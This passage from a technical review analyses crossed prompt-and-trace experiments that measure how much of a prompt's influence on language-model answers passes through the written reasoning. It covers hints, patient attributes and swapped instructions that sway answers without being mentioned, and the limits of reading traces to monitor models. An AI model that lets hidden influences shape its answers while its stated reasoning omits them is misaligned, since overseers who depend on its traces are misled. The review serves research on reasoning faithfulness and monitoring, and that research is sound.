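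The overlap disappears on the log-odds scale, where the interaction is about −0.01. Restoring the trace multiplies the odds of success by about 11 under either instruction, and restoring the instruction multiplies them by about 25 with either trace. The 27-point overlap still matters for predicting failures, but it is weaker evidence that the model can take the goal from either text, because the 100% ceiling on the success rate could produce the overlap by itself.

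### Differences between tasks

The paper also gives the success rates for each task, and these reveal patterns that the averages hide:

| Task | A | B | D | C | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the bowl on top of the cabinet | 96.7 | 98.3 | 71.7 | 0.0 | −73.3 |
| Put the cream cheese in the bowl | 98.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 30.0 | −58.3 |
| Put the bowl on the stove | 98.3 | 83.3 | 33.3 | 13.3 | −5.0 |
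| Put the wine bottle on the rack | 91.7 | 53.3 | 10.0 | 0.0 | +28.4 |

In the cream cheese task, the prompt and the reasoning are almost fully redundant. Altering either one alone lowers the rate by 5 points, while altering both lowers it by 68.3. For the wine bottle and the rack, the model needs both texts, and restoring just one leaves it far below its normal rate. The interaction is negative in seven of the ten tasks and positive in three. The standard error across tasks is about 10.6 points, so a 95% interval for the average runs from roughly −51 to −3. This is reasonable evidence of overlap on this scale, but the amount is very uncertain.

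The near-zero result on the log-odds scale also depends on pooling the tasks. Several tasks have success rates of 0% or 100%, so their log-odds need a correction, commonly adding half a success and half a failure to every cell. With this correction, the interaction is negative in eight of the ten tasks and averages about −1.2. But more than half of that comes from the bowl and the cabinet, and the average is only 1.6 standard errors from zero. Ten tasks are too few to tell on the log-odds scale whether the texts overlap.

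### How comparable the conditions are

B and C contain different altered traces. In C, the model wrote its trace from the swapped instruction. In B, the model wrote its trace from the intact instruction, and a program then replaced the names with ones newly drawn for each episode. This difference doesn't affect the rescue, which compares only C and D. But the pure direct effect and the interaction both use B, and by their definitions, B should contain a trace written from the swapped instruction. Their values, 65.0 and −27.0, are therefore approximations.

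The choice of names may also affect the robot's success. Most names on the list belong to objects that aren't in the scene, so a swapped instruction is often impossible to carry out. The researchers inspected five episodes of the stove task in condition B. The robot succeeded in the three where the object named in the trace was absent (a basket, a moka pot and milk). It failed in the two where the named object was cream cheese, which was on the table, and acted on the cream cheese instead. Five episodes can only suggest a pattern, but if it holds, how much altering the trace reduces the robot's success depends heavily on which names are drawn.

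The conditions also differed in how the model received its trace. In A and C, the model wrote the trace and continued straight to the actions. In B and D, the researchers inserted the trace in a separate step, which doubled the markers at its beginning and end. To compare the two routes, they reinserted the model's own trace at a single moment in a task from another set. No component of the first action changed by more than 0.024, about a quarter of that action's largest movement component. They did not measure how the route affected success over whole episodes.

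B and D both enter the interaction with a minus sign, so if insertion lowers success, the true overlap is larger than 27 points. To explain the overlap away, insertion would have to raise success by an average of 13.5 points in B and D, which seems unlikely. The two texts also contradict each other only in B and D. If the contradiction confuses the model, it lowers both success rates and makes the interaction less negative. The −27.0 may therefore reflect a larger overlap, partly offset by this confusion. The shortfall of 38.0 points in D can likewise combine the pull of the wrong instruction, confusion from the conflicting texts and any effect of insertion.

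An episode also contains many decisions, unlike a single answer to a question. Once the robot moves differently in two conditions, the camera images also differ, so the results show the effect of altering the text throughout an episode.

Testing more tasks and other models would help, but repeating the same episodes would not, because the model and simulator are deterministic. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier test in which researchers paired traces with mismatched instructions. One robot policy, GraspVLA, carried out the task in the trace in 94.2% of trials and never the task in the instruction.

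### The missing controls

The most useful missing control is an empty trace under the swapped instruction. Going from C to D both removes a wrong trace and supplies a right one, so the 47.8-point rescue combines the two effects. If success with an empty trace were 50%, for example, removing the wrong trace would account for 38.5 of those points. Trinh and colleagues also suggest reinserting the model's own trace over whole episodes, to measure the effect of insertion, and counting how often the robot pursues the swapped goal. Rewording the instruction with synonyms would help separate the wrong instruction's influence from the drop in success caused by conflict. A strict crossed design would also need the trace from condition C inserted under the intact instruction.

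*The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) sets out a protocol with several such controls. It concerns diffusion language models, which start from masked positions and fill them in over many steps rather than writing from left to right. The prompt contains either correct or corrupt evidence, and the experimenters replace the 64 positions reserved for reasoning with one of five things:

| Replacement | What it controls for or tests |
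|---|---|
| Reasoning written from the same evidence | the effect of transplanting in itself |
| Reasoning written from the opposite evidence | the influence of contrary reasoning |
| Reasoning written without evidence | reasoning that owes nothing to either version |
| The opposite reasoning with its tokens shuffled | the presence of certain words, without their order |
| Masks only | the absence of supplied reasoning |

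The experiment has 4,500 runs across three models, 150 questions and two kinds of evidence. Every run includes a replacement, so no comparison is between native text and inserted text.

### A crossed experiment with text questions

In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) crossed prompts and traces in language models, using text-only questions and evidence. The questions come from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two datasets that require combining facts from several paragraphs. In one experiment, the reference prompt contained the paragraphs that support the answer, and the altered prompt contained only distractors, paragraphs that don't support it. The model wrote a trace from each prompt, and the researchers then paired each trace with each set of paragraphs. All four conditions used stored traces, and the same altered trace appeared under both prompts, which avoids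 two weaknesses of the robot experiment.

The table gives the share of exactly correct answers on 2,000 HotpotQA questions:

| Paragraphs at answer time | Trace written from | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| supporting | supporting | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| supporting | distractors | 17.0% | 12.7% |
| distractors | supporting | 48.2% | 52.5% |
| distractors | distractors | 8.6% | 10.4% |

The paper doesn't split these rates into effects, but the same arithmetic applies. For Qwen3-4B, the pure direct effect is 8.4 points, the pure indirect effect is 39.6 and the interaction is −2.6. For Qwen3-14B, they are 2.3, 42.1 and +1.2. Most of the benefit of good paragraphs passes through the trace, and giving a model the right paragraphs after it has written a trace from distractors helps little.

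The choice of scale matters here too, but in the opposite way to the robot experiment. For Qwen3-4B, the effects are nearly additive in percentage points, but they interact on the log-odds scale, with an interaction of about −0.55. The supporting paragraphs multiply the odds of a correct answer by 2.2 after a poor trace, but by only 1.3 after a good one.

### The format of the answer

In those runs, the researchers placed the stored trace in the model's own thinking section, after the paragraphs, and the model answered immediately. They call this format *continuation*. They also tested a *separate call*, in which a new request contains the question, the trace and the paragraphs, in that order, and the model's thinking is switched off. They used both formats with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma4-E4B.

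The table gives the benefit of having supporting paragraphs rather than distractors at answer time on HotpotQA, in percentage points. The interaction is the second column minus the third, which the paper doesn't calculate:

| Model and format | After a trace from supporting paragraphs | After a trace from distractors | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, continuation | 5.1 | 3.4 | +1.7 |
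| gpt-oss-20b, separate call | 7.4 | 25.2 | −17.8 |
| Gemma4-E4B, continuation | 1.0 | 0.3 | +0.7 |
| Gemma4-E4B, separate call | 10.3 | 45.0 | −34.7 |

Under continuation, the paragraphs have little effect on the answer, whatever the trace contains. In a separate call, good paragraphs often let the models recover from a poor trace, but they add little to a good one. This redundancy between trace and paragraphs comes from the format alone, since the models, traces and paragraphs are the same in both formats. A small interaction in one format therefore doesn't imply a small interaction in the other.

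### Conflicting evidence

A poor trace may contain little information about the answer, so Li and colleagues also tested traces that clearly contained a different answer. They replaced the correct answer throughout the supporting paragraphs with another of the same type, such as a different birthplace for Jimmy Fallon. They kept a pair of original and edited versions only if the model's trace for each contained that version's answer and not the other. This left 533 HotpotQA pairs for gpt-oss-20b.

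For the same four conditions, the next table shows the share of answers that match the original answer. Li and colleagues report only an average for the two conditions in which the paragraphs and trace agree, so the approximate values assume that the model was equally accurate in both.

| Paragraphs | Trace written from | Continuation | Separate call |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | original | about 97% | about 96% |
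| original | edited | 31.7% | 84.4% |
| edited | original | 77.1% | 22.5% |
| edited | edited | at most about 3% | at most about 4% |

The total effect is about 95 points and the interaction about −10 in both formats, but the route differs. Under continuation, restoring the original trace recovers about 75 points and restoring the original paragraphs about 30. In a separate call, the trace recovers about 20 and the paragraphs over 80. An experimenter who measured only the total effect and the interaction would miss this reversal.

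Deleting the trace would miss this effect too, because a model can do well without its trace and still follow the trace when it conflicts with the paragraphs. When the two agreed, replacing the trace with a placeholder lowered gpt-oss-20b's score by 4.7 points in both formats. When they disagreed, the model followed the current paragraphs in 24.0% of cases under continuation and 78.0% in a separate call. Across three models and both question sets, the effect of deletion differed between formats by at most 4.7 points, while the tendency to follow the paragraphs differed by 29.9 to 60.6 points.

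Much of the difference came from which text the model received last. When the researchers moved the paragraphs before the trace in the separate call, Gemma4-E4B followed the paragraphs 36.4 points less often on HotpotQA, and Qwen3-14B 31.3 points less often. For gpt-oss-20b the drop was only 7.2 points, so the placement of the trace in the thinking section, or the instruction that went with it, mattered more. Telling Qwen3-14B to check the trace against the paragraphs had almost no effect. It followed the trace in 73.6% of conflicts with this warning and 72.2% without it. Letting it reason again from the current paragraphs raised the share of answers that followed them from 14.1% to 86.6%.

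The models' background knowledge also affected the results. They followed an outdated trace more often when it stated the original answer, which they may have learned in training, than when it stated the invented one. Some edited paragraphs may also have contained clues to the original answer. The results cover only traces that clearly state an answer, and a vague trace might be easier to override.

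### Tables with empty cells

Many experiments fill only part of the four-cell table. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked three reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a sentence into the trace about avoiding one obvious choice. The share of lists that included that choice fell from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the reason given. In a driving task, *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaced the trace with an incorrect one but kept the image the same. The model's score on navigation decisions fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. Both results show that the trace strongly affects the answer, but only with the prompt held fixed.

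Transplant experiments test a different combination of prompt and reasoning. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) moves traces written under a misleading cue to the same question without the cue, as *Thought Branches* does with hints. This covers one of the two mixed combinations, but the effect of adding the cue to the prompt while keeping a clean trace remains unknown.

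Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, came closer to a full table. They had GPT-4 alter questions, for example to ask whether Poseidon is similar to Neptune rather than to the god Vulcan, and obtained a trace for each version. They then compared the intact condition with one in which only the question changed and one in which only the trace changed. On StrategyQA, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 22.2 points when the question changed and by 40.0 when the trace changed. Paul and colleagues call these the natural direct and indirect effects, but both are measured from the intact condition, so each includes the interaction between question and trace.

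Their formulas don't use the condition in which both the question and the trace change, but the interaction depends on it. The losses from changing each one alone sum to 62.2 points. If the loss from changing both were 80 points, the interaction would be −17.8, meaning that the question and trace overlap. If the loss were 40 points, the interaction would be +22.2, meaning that the model needs both to be intact.

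## Separating influence through the reasoning from influence around it

When two prompts differ in a single feature, such as a professor's opinion or a patient's sex, a crossed design shows how much of that feature's influence reaches the answer through the trace. The experimenter samples many traces from each prompt, pastes each trace under both prompts, and averages the results in each of the four conditions. She can record the probability that the model assigns to the answer of interest after each trace. This is more precise than sampling one answer per trace and counting, because the only randomness left is the variation between traces. It requires access to the model's token probabilities and an answer short enough to score, such as a letter.

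### Why one trace per prompt is not enough

Suppose the model writes only two kinds of trace about the driest continent. Without the hint, 10% of its traces argue from Australia's deserts. With the hint, 60% do. The rest argue for Antarctica. The probability that the model then answers C (Australia) depends on both the prompt and the trace:

| Prompt | After an Antarctica trace | After a desert trace |
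|---|---|---|
| No hint | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Hint | 0.45 | 0.95 |

Averaging over each mix of traces gives the four conditions:

| Prompt | Traces written without the hint | Traces written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Hint | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Starting from the top left, adding the hint to the prompt raises the probability of C by 0.39, and swapping in the hinted traces raises it by 0.30. Doing both raises it by 0.64, so the interaction is −0.05.

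Under *greedy decoding*, the model always picks the most probable next token, so it writes the same trace every time for a given prompt. If it writes an Antarctica trace without the hint and a desert trace with it, the indirect effect is 0.60, twice the average over sampled traces. If the hint had raised the share of desert traces to only 40%, greedy decoding might have produced an Antarctica trace with and without the hint. The indirect effect would then have been 0, although the average over sampled traces would have been 0.18.

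Using the same random seed for both prompts doesn't solve this. Bürger and colleagues point out that removing even an irrelevant sentence slightly changes the token probabilities, and the two runs then diverge. Two seeds could produce identical traces under the first prompt and different answers under the second, so the same text would count as influenced with one seed but not the other.

Smaller effects take more traces to detect. Hao and colleagues sampled 100 responses per question and condition, which was plenty for the drops of more than 50 percentage points that they found. Bürger and colleagues wanted to detect effects as small as 8 points. They calculate that a feature with no effect could pass this threshold by chance up to 14% of the time with 100 traces per prompt, but less than 0.02% of the time with 1,000.

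The threshold also makes the effects that pass look too large on average, because a feature whose true effect is close to 8 points passes mainly when chance has inflated its estimate. Bürger and colleagues therefore used one batch of 1,000 traces to select features and a second batch to measure them. For their thyroid task alone, the full plan required 23 million traces, or roughly 1,000 hours on an A100 processor. They usually cut the computation by a factor of two to five by first sampling 200 traces without each feature and dropping features with an estimated effect below 3 points.

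### Hints that the trace leaves out

Zaman and Srivastava used the swap to find out how unmentioned hints influence the answer. They used three kinds of hint. The professor hint is the sentence from the continent example. The metadata hint puts the suggested answer in XML tags, which programs use to label data. The black-squares hint marks the right option in four worked examples, then the suggested option in the question itself.

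The main experiments tested three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on questions from ARC-Easy, OpenbookQA and StrategyQA. Further experiments repeated part of the work on OpenbookQA and StrategyQA with a compressed version of Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B. The cases of interest were those where the hint had switched the answer to the suggested option but the trace didn't mention the hint.

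Both of their effects start from the clean prompt and its own trace:

direct effect = p(hinted answer | hint, clean trace) − p(hinted answer | no hint, clean trace)

indirect effect = p(hinted answer | no hint, hinted trace) − p(hinted answer | no hint, clean trace)

With the professor hint, every indirect effect for the three smaller models differed significantly from zero. For Gemma-3-4B, the direct effect was larger than the indirect effect on OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy, while for Llama-3-8B the indirect effect was larger on OpenbookQA and StrategyQA. The direct effect was generally larger with the metadata hint, and the indirect effect was generally larger with the black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the metadata reveals the answer, so the model needs the trace only to justify it, whereas the squares are subtler, so the trace plays a larger role.

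One example shows how a hint can influence the answer through reasoning that never mentions it. The question asks what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a hint, the model correctly wrote that the path must be complete, or "closed". With a metadata hint for "open", it wrote that the path must be unobstructed and concluded that it must be open. Someone who read only the second trace would see confusion about the word "open" and have no reason to suspect a hint.

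In several settings where a hint changed the answer but the trace didn't mention it, the hint's indirect effect through the trace was larger than its direct effect. We therefore can't conclude from the omission alone that the hint bypassed the trace and that the trace is a justification added afterwards. That conclusion is closer to the truth for the metadata hint, but only the swap reveals this difference between hints, since the traces almost always omitted the metadata hint too.

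The researchers also decoded the models' intermediate activations into words. Hint-related words appeared among the top five candidates near the word "answer", around transitions such as "however", and at the start of numbered steps, even in traces that never contained those words. This suggests that information about the hint was present while the model wrote, but doesn't establish that it changed anything, so the researchers also needed the swap.

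### Limits of the hint study

The study generated traces by greedy decoding, apparently one per prompt. Averaging over many questions makes the overall result more stable, but the result still applies only to greedy traces, and a model that samples its reasoning could behave differently.

Comparing the three hints is also difficult because they switched the answers to different questions, and to very different numbers of them. On ARC-Easy, which has 2,376 questions, the numbers of switched answers were:

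| Model | Professor | Metadata | Black squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 1,427 | 2,282 | 69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 161 | 160 | 95 |
| Llama-3-8B | 345 | 1,125 | 70 |

The metadata hint switched nearly all of Gemma's answers, while the black-squares hint switched only 3%. A different line of reasoning may have easily swayed the model on those few questions, which could explain some of the larger indirect effect. For Llama-3-8B, most traces written under the black-squares hint were empty or contained only end markers, which left too little data on two of the three question sets.

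Zaman and Srivastava report separately that hinted traces lower the probability of the other options, and treat this as a second way a trace can affect the answer. But if the model assigns almost all its probability to the listed options, a fall in the others' combined probability is nearly equivalent to a rise in the hinted option's. The two analyses can differ only when some probability goes to tokens that aren't options.

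Neither of the study's formulas uses the run with both the hint and the hinted trace. The researchers had already done this run to find the switched answers, so with almost no extra work they could also have recorded its probability and calculated the total effect and the interaction.

### A negative indirect effect

Under the metadata hint, Qwen-3-32B had a negative indirect effect on both OpenbookQA and StrategyQA, meaning that with the clean prompt, traces written with the hint made the hinted answer less likely than traces written without it. Yet when the hint was in the prompt, the model had given the hinted answer after those same traces. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that reasoning models' traces may have a suppressive effect when the hint is implicit.

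The negative effect can't be very large. The hinted option was always one that the model had not chosen in the clean run, so its probability was low to begin with and had little room to fall. The more interesting question is what outweighed the trace, and two quite different patterns would fit. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 in the clean run, 0.04 when only the trace is hinted, and 0.90 when both prompt and trace are:

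| | Hint overrides any trace | Hint needs its own trace |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the hint and a clean trace | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Direct effect | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Indirect effect | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Interaction | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Total effect | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the first pattern, the hint acts on the answer directly, whatever the model has written. In the second, the hint has little effect when placed above a clean trace, but it leads the model to write a trace that leaves the answer open, perhaps by weighing two options without deciding between them, and the hint then settles the answer. Direct effects generally dominated under this hint, which favours the first pattern, but the interaction that would have settled the matter was not published.

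### An unnamed influence on a diagnosis

The hint questions were easy enough for a model to answer without reasoning. Bürger and colleagues looked for unmentioned influences in tasks where the model needs its reasoning trace. Their thyroid task uses 2,138 patient records collected by the Garvan Institute in the 1980s. The prompt describes a patient by 22 attributes, including age, sex, medication and laboratory values, and Qwen3-8B must choose one of ten diagnoses. The researchers removed an attribute by deleting the text that states it.

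Two attributes mattered more than the traces suggested: the patient's sex and "query on thyroxine", which records whether there was a question about the patient's use of that hormone. The researchers divided each attribute's total effect on the probability of a correct diagnosis by the probability with the attribute present. This gives the minimum share of correct diagnoses that the attribute influenced, which was at least the 19% already mentioned for sex and 24% for the thyroxine query. The true shares could be higher. If a model always relied on a laboratory value but could get half the diagnoses right without it, this calculation would give 50%, although the value influenced every diagnosis.

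Another language model checked whether the traces used each attribute to support or rule out a diagnosis, since many traces just repeat the patient's details at the start. Almost none used the patient's sex or the thyroxine query. The researchers read ten traces for each of these attributes and agreed with the model's label every time.

They then restricted the analysis to patients whom Qwen3-8B diagnosed correctly less than 1% of the time without a trace. For these patients, the trace can't have been a justification for a diagnosis the model had already reached from the prompt alone. But the patient's sex could still have influenced the answer without going through the trace. The model might have needed its reasoning only to interpret the laboratory values, and then taken sex into account when it chose the letter.

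### The direct effect where the answer settles

To test this possibility, the researchers took, for each patient, 1,000 traces that the model had written without the attribute in its prompt. They stopped each trace at 20 evenly spaced points, closed the model's thinking section and added "The final answer is:". They found the earliest point after which the most probable answer no longer changed. At that point they restored the attribute to the prompt, kept the trace up to there fixed, and measured how much the probability of the correct diagnosis changed.

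The choice of point in the trace matters because the direct effect was close to zero at both ends. Near the beginning, the model hasn't yet done the reasoning it needs for the diagnosis, so the attribute can't help. Near the end, the trace usually already contains the answer, and the model copies it.

The table gives the average direct effect as a share of the total effect. All these patients had the same diagnosis, compensated hypothyroidism:

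| Attribute | Patients | Words and internal state of the trace fixed | Only words fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient sex | 13 | 7% | 8% |
| Query on thyroxine | 14 | 14% | 22% |

The last column is higher because the model recomputes its hidden states over the same words with the attribute in its context, which gives the attribute another way to affect the answer. With either method, the direct effect is a small part of the total. Bürger and colleagues conclude that the model largely can't apply the attribute's influence separately from the reasoning it needs. They suggest that sex may slightly bias many steps, or that the model may use different normal ranges for men and women without writing this down.

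This evidence agrees with the hint study and comes from a harder task, with far more sampling per case. But it covers only two attributes, with about a dozen patients for each, and one model with 8 billion parameters. The percentages also compare different outcomes, because the direct effect comes from a forced early answer and the total effect from complete traces. The probability of the correct diagnosis mostly rose in a single jump within each trace. By the first of the 20 points after that jump, it may already be too late for the attribute to change the answer, which would make the direct effect look smaller than it was just before the jump.

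### What the remainder contains

If 7% of the effect of sex is direct, the other 93% includes both the indirect effect through the trace and the interaction. The experiment has no condition that separates the two.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) makes the same subtraction for AI agents that take a series of actions. It measures the direct effect by changing one action and keeping the later ones as they were, then subtracts this from the total effect to get the mediated effect. An earlier version checked the mediated effect against the difference between the total and direct effects, and reported that they matched to within 5.55 × 10⁻¹⁷. The current version removes the figure because the program calculated the mediated effect by that subtraction, so the check could only detect rounding errors. It instead checks the method on a simulated chain of actions in which half the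 effect was known in advance to be mediated.

For the thyroid task, the missing condition would use traces written with the patient's sex in the prompt, and delete it before the model answers. Suppose the total effect is 10 percentage points. Two quite different results would both fit a direct effect of 7%:

| | Sex acts within the trace | Sex acts with the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 10.0 | 10.0 |
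| Direct effect | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Indirect effect, from the missing condition | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Interaction | 0.3 | 7.3 |

In the first case, the patient's sex has already had its effect by the time the trace is complete, so deleting it then makes little difference. In the second, the trace leads to the correct diagnosis mainly if the model can still see the patient's sex when it answers. For example, the trace might leave a borderline laboratory value uninterpreted, so that the model has to apply the range for men or women when it answers. The researchers already had traces written with each attribute, which they needed for the total effect, so they would only have had to force early answers from those traces in the same way.

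### Front-door adjustment

Some researchers use a formula to estimate the prompt's effect through the trace, without swapping any traces. *Front-door adjustment* is a method for data in which an unobserved factor influences both a cause and its outcome, so that their correlation is misleading. It estimates how the cause changes a mediator, then how the mediator changes the outcome, and combines the two:

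P(answer | do(prompt)) = Σ P(trace | prompt) × [Σ P(answer | trace, prompt') × P(prompt')]

Here, do(prompt) means an intervention on the prompt. The outer sum runs over traces, and the inner sum runs over all prompts that might have come before a trace, each weighted by how common it is.

*Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions under which the formula is valid. The mediator must lie on every causal path from prompt to answer. The prompt and mediator must have no unblocked common cause. Any common cause of the mediator and answer must act through the prompt, so that holding the prompt fixed removes its influence.

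*Causal Prompting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to improve a model's answers. The model writes several traces for a question, which an algorithm groups by similarity. The size of each group estimates P(trace | prompt). The researchers take one typical trace from each group and show the model similar worked examples, each with a wrong and a corrected line of reasoning. The model then revises the trace and answers several times. The final answer is the one with the most votes, weighted by group size.

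### Why a direct path breaks the formula

The numbers for the continent question show what happens when the first condition fails. Suppose half of all prompts contain the hint. The inner sum is then 0.25 for an Antarctica trace, the average of 0.05 and 0.45, and 0.80 for a desert trace. Weighting these by the share of each kind of trace gives:

without the hint: 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.305

with the hint: 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.580

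The estimated effect of the hint is 0.275, but its true total effect is 0.64. The estimate equals the average of the trace's effects under the two prompts, which are 0.30 without the hint and 0.25 with it. The formula therefore measures an average indirect effect and omits the hint's direct influence. If the hint changed the answer only directly, both prompts would produce the same mix of traces and the estimate would be zero.

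The experimenter also does not need the formula here, because she chose which prompts contain the hint. No unobserved factor could have influenced that choice, so the ordinary runs give the correct probabilities of 0.11 and 0.75.

Zhang and colleagues describe the unobserved factor as a bias from training, or as implicit reasoning that the model follows instead of its written trace. But a model's implicit reasoning about a question depends on the question. The causal graph should therefore include a path from the prompt through the implicit reasoning to the answer, bypassing the trace. This path is a reason to doubt the method's first condition, and it arises from the same problem that motivates the method.

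### How its users reply

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they simplify the graph by leaving out any link between the unobserved factor and the trace, arguing that models often reason correctly at first and go wrong only in the last step. This is a reason to assume that the trace and answer have no hidden common cause, but it does not address the direct path from prompt to answer. A model that goes wrong in the last step after sound reasoning may well be responding to something in the prompt.

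Zhao, Ren and colleagues consider the standard conditions too strict for questions that come with documents, because the documents can influence both the question and the trace. Their *conditional* front-door adjustment takes the documents into account, which weakens the requirements about common causes, but it still requires the mediator to lie on every causal path from prompt to answer. *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (2026) uses a short reasoning sketch as the mediator and applies standard front-door adjustment to some tasks and the conditional version to others.

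They also argue that nobody can intervene on the question because it is fixed in practice. Instead, they vary the documents by replacing important names with invented alternatives, and choose the answer with the highest estimated effect. This is a reasonable way to rank answers to one question, but measuring an effect of the prompt requires comparing two prompts, and a fixed question provides only one. An experimenter can also change the question, as Paul and colleagues did with Neptune and Vulcan.

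The strongest argument for these methods is that they improve accuracy. With Llama 3, Causal Prompting solved 88.0% of GSM8K problems, compared with 82.4% for a simple majority vote over sampled traces. On sentiment questions that other researchers had altered to mislead models, it scored 78.7% against 73.5%. It was slightly less accurate on the original versions (79.8% against 80.6%). The extra worked examples and the chance to revise each trace could produce these gains even if the causal graph were wrong. Improving accuracy is also a different goal from measurement, because a method that corrects a model's bias is meant to change the model's answers.

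A direct test would compare the front-door estimate with the total effect from ordinary runs. The two should agree more closely in a model that can't access the question while it answers, such as the masked models of Wang and colleagues. Even in those models, a formula that treats the written trace as the only mediator would miss any influence through the trace's hidden states.

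## Written reasoning and hidden states as mediators

When an experimenter pastes a stored trace under a new prompt, the words stay the same, but the model processes them again. At each token, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, from that token and the text before it. The computations at later tokens use these states. If the desert trace now follows a prompt without the professor's hint, the hidden states at the word "rain" can differ from those in the original run. The trace can therefore pass different information to the answer even when its words are fixed.

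### Fixed words or fixed states

An experimenter with access to the network's internals can also hold the states fixed. She saves the states that the model computed over the trace in the original run and inserts them into the new run, so that the model computes only the answer afresh. In the continent example, the probability of answer C might be:

| Prompt at answer time | Words of the trace | States over the trace | Probability of C |
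|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | Antarctica | computed without the hint | 0.10 |
| No hint | desert | recomputed without the hint | 0.60 |
| No hint | desert | kept from the hinted run | 0.85 |
| Hint | desert | computed with the hint | 0.90 |

The hint's total effect is 0.80. If the mediator is only the words of the trace, the trace accounts for 0.50 of this, and restoring the hint to the prompt adds the other 0.30. If the mediator also includes the hidden states, the trace accounts for 0.75 and restoring the hint adds 0.05. The difference of 0.25 comes from the hint's influence on how the model represents the same words. This influence is part of the direct effect when only the words are fixed, and part of the indirect effect when the states are fixed too. Both splits count any interaction as part of the direct effect. Bürger and colleagues measured the direct effect both ways for their thyroid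 records and found that it was larger with only the words fixed.

The words are the right mediator for someone who monitors traces by reading them, because she cannot see an influence on the states alone. The states are better for finding out when the model's computation took place. However, the state at "rain" might only store a copy of the professor's opinion for the answer to use later. A large effect through the states is therefore weak evidence that the model did any of the computation for its answer during the reasoning.

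Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, replayed the same recorded trace after a prompt with a cue and after a control prompt. They then added part of the difference between the two runs' hidden states to the control run, at the positions where the model predicts the answer. They had specified in advance that this should raise the target answer's score on average, and the intervention failed that test. An analysis they designed after seeing the results correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall in 73 of 82 cases. An average near zero can hide real effects in opposite directions, so this result is a good reason to run a new test, but it does not confirm the effect.

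Hu and colleagues also warn that changing the states at a few positions may not reproduce the effect of changing the whole prompt, because the states at all other positions still come from the old prompt. In their tests on rewritten logic questions, the two effects still differed substantially.

### Text, states or computing time

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) compares three explanations of why reasoning helps. The first is the content of the written trace. The second is the path of the hidden states, which the text only partly reflects. The third is computing time, because a longer trace gives the model more computation steps whatever its content. On some tasks, meaningless filler tokens preserve much of the benefit of reasoning.

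The explanations make different predictions. If the text matters most, changing a relevant step should change the answer, and filler of the same length should not be an adequate replacement. If computing time matters most, any method that uses the same amount of it should do about as well. If the hidden states matter most, they should often contain the answer before the text does, and changing them should change the answer even when the text is incomplete or missing.

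Wang concludes that the evidence favours hidden states as a default assumption, with exceptions. The text can matter more when a task forces the model to use an explicit structure, such as when it passes its checklist to an external tool. Wang also notes that few studies keep computing time constant, and says that the case for this default would weaken if edits to the text repeatedly had more influence than comparable edits to the states.

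Edits to the hidden states and edits to the written reasoning are hard to compare. An edit to the states can change thousands of numbers at once and produce values that no prompt would. An edit to the text changes a few words, which the model may detect as an error and correct. A larger effect from editing the states therefore doesn't establish that the prompt normally influences the answer through them. The words also affect the answer only through hidden states, so the two routes are not fully separate. It is easier to study how much of the effect remains when the model recomputes the states from the words alone.

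Some experiments suggest that hidden states can contain information missing from the written reasoning. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) uses school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The researchers saved a model's hidden states during step-by-step reasoning, then inserted them one at a time into a run where the same model had to answer the same question directly. Some transfers produced the correct answer even though the original written trace was wrong. States from words such as verbs and names led to correct reasoning more often than states from mathematical symbols.

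*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a similar procedure for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The transferred state replaces the state in the same layer at the end of the direct-answer prompt. Since the prompt and the model stay the same and the model always picks the most probable token, any change in the answer comes from the transferred state. But a 200-token trace in a 32-layer model has 6,400 states to try, and some could produce the right answer by luck. The share of states that work is therefore more informative than whether any state works.

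### Decoding an answer before the trace

If a model has settled on an answer before it starts to reason, the written reasoning might only justify that answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) looks for such early answers in five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. It uses four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a statement contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether a social interaction is acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports is plausible.

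They recorded the hidden state at the last token before the trace, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". On 500 training questions, they averaged the states that came before a final "yes" and those that came before a final "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

w = average state before "yes" − average state before "no"

A *probe* then scores each of 500 new questions by how closely its state points in the direction w. The measure of success is the *AUC*, the probability that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The results for Gemma 2 9B were:

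| Task | AUC before the trace | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.999 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Social interactions | 0.996 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Sports | 0.956 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
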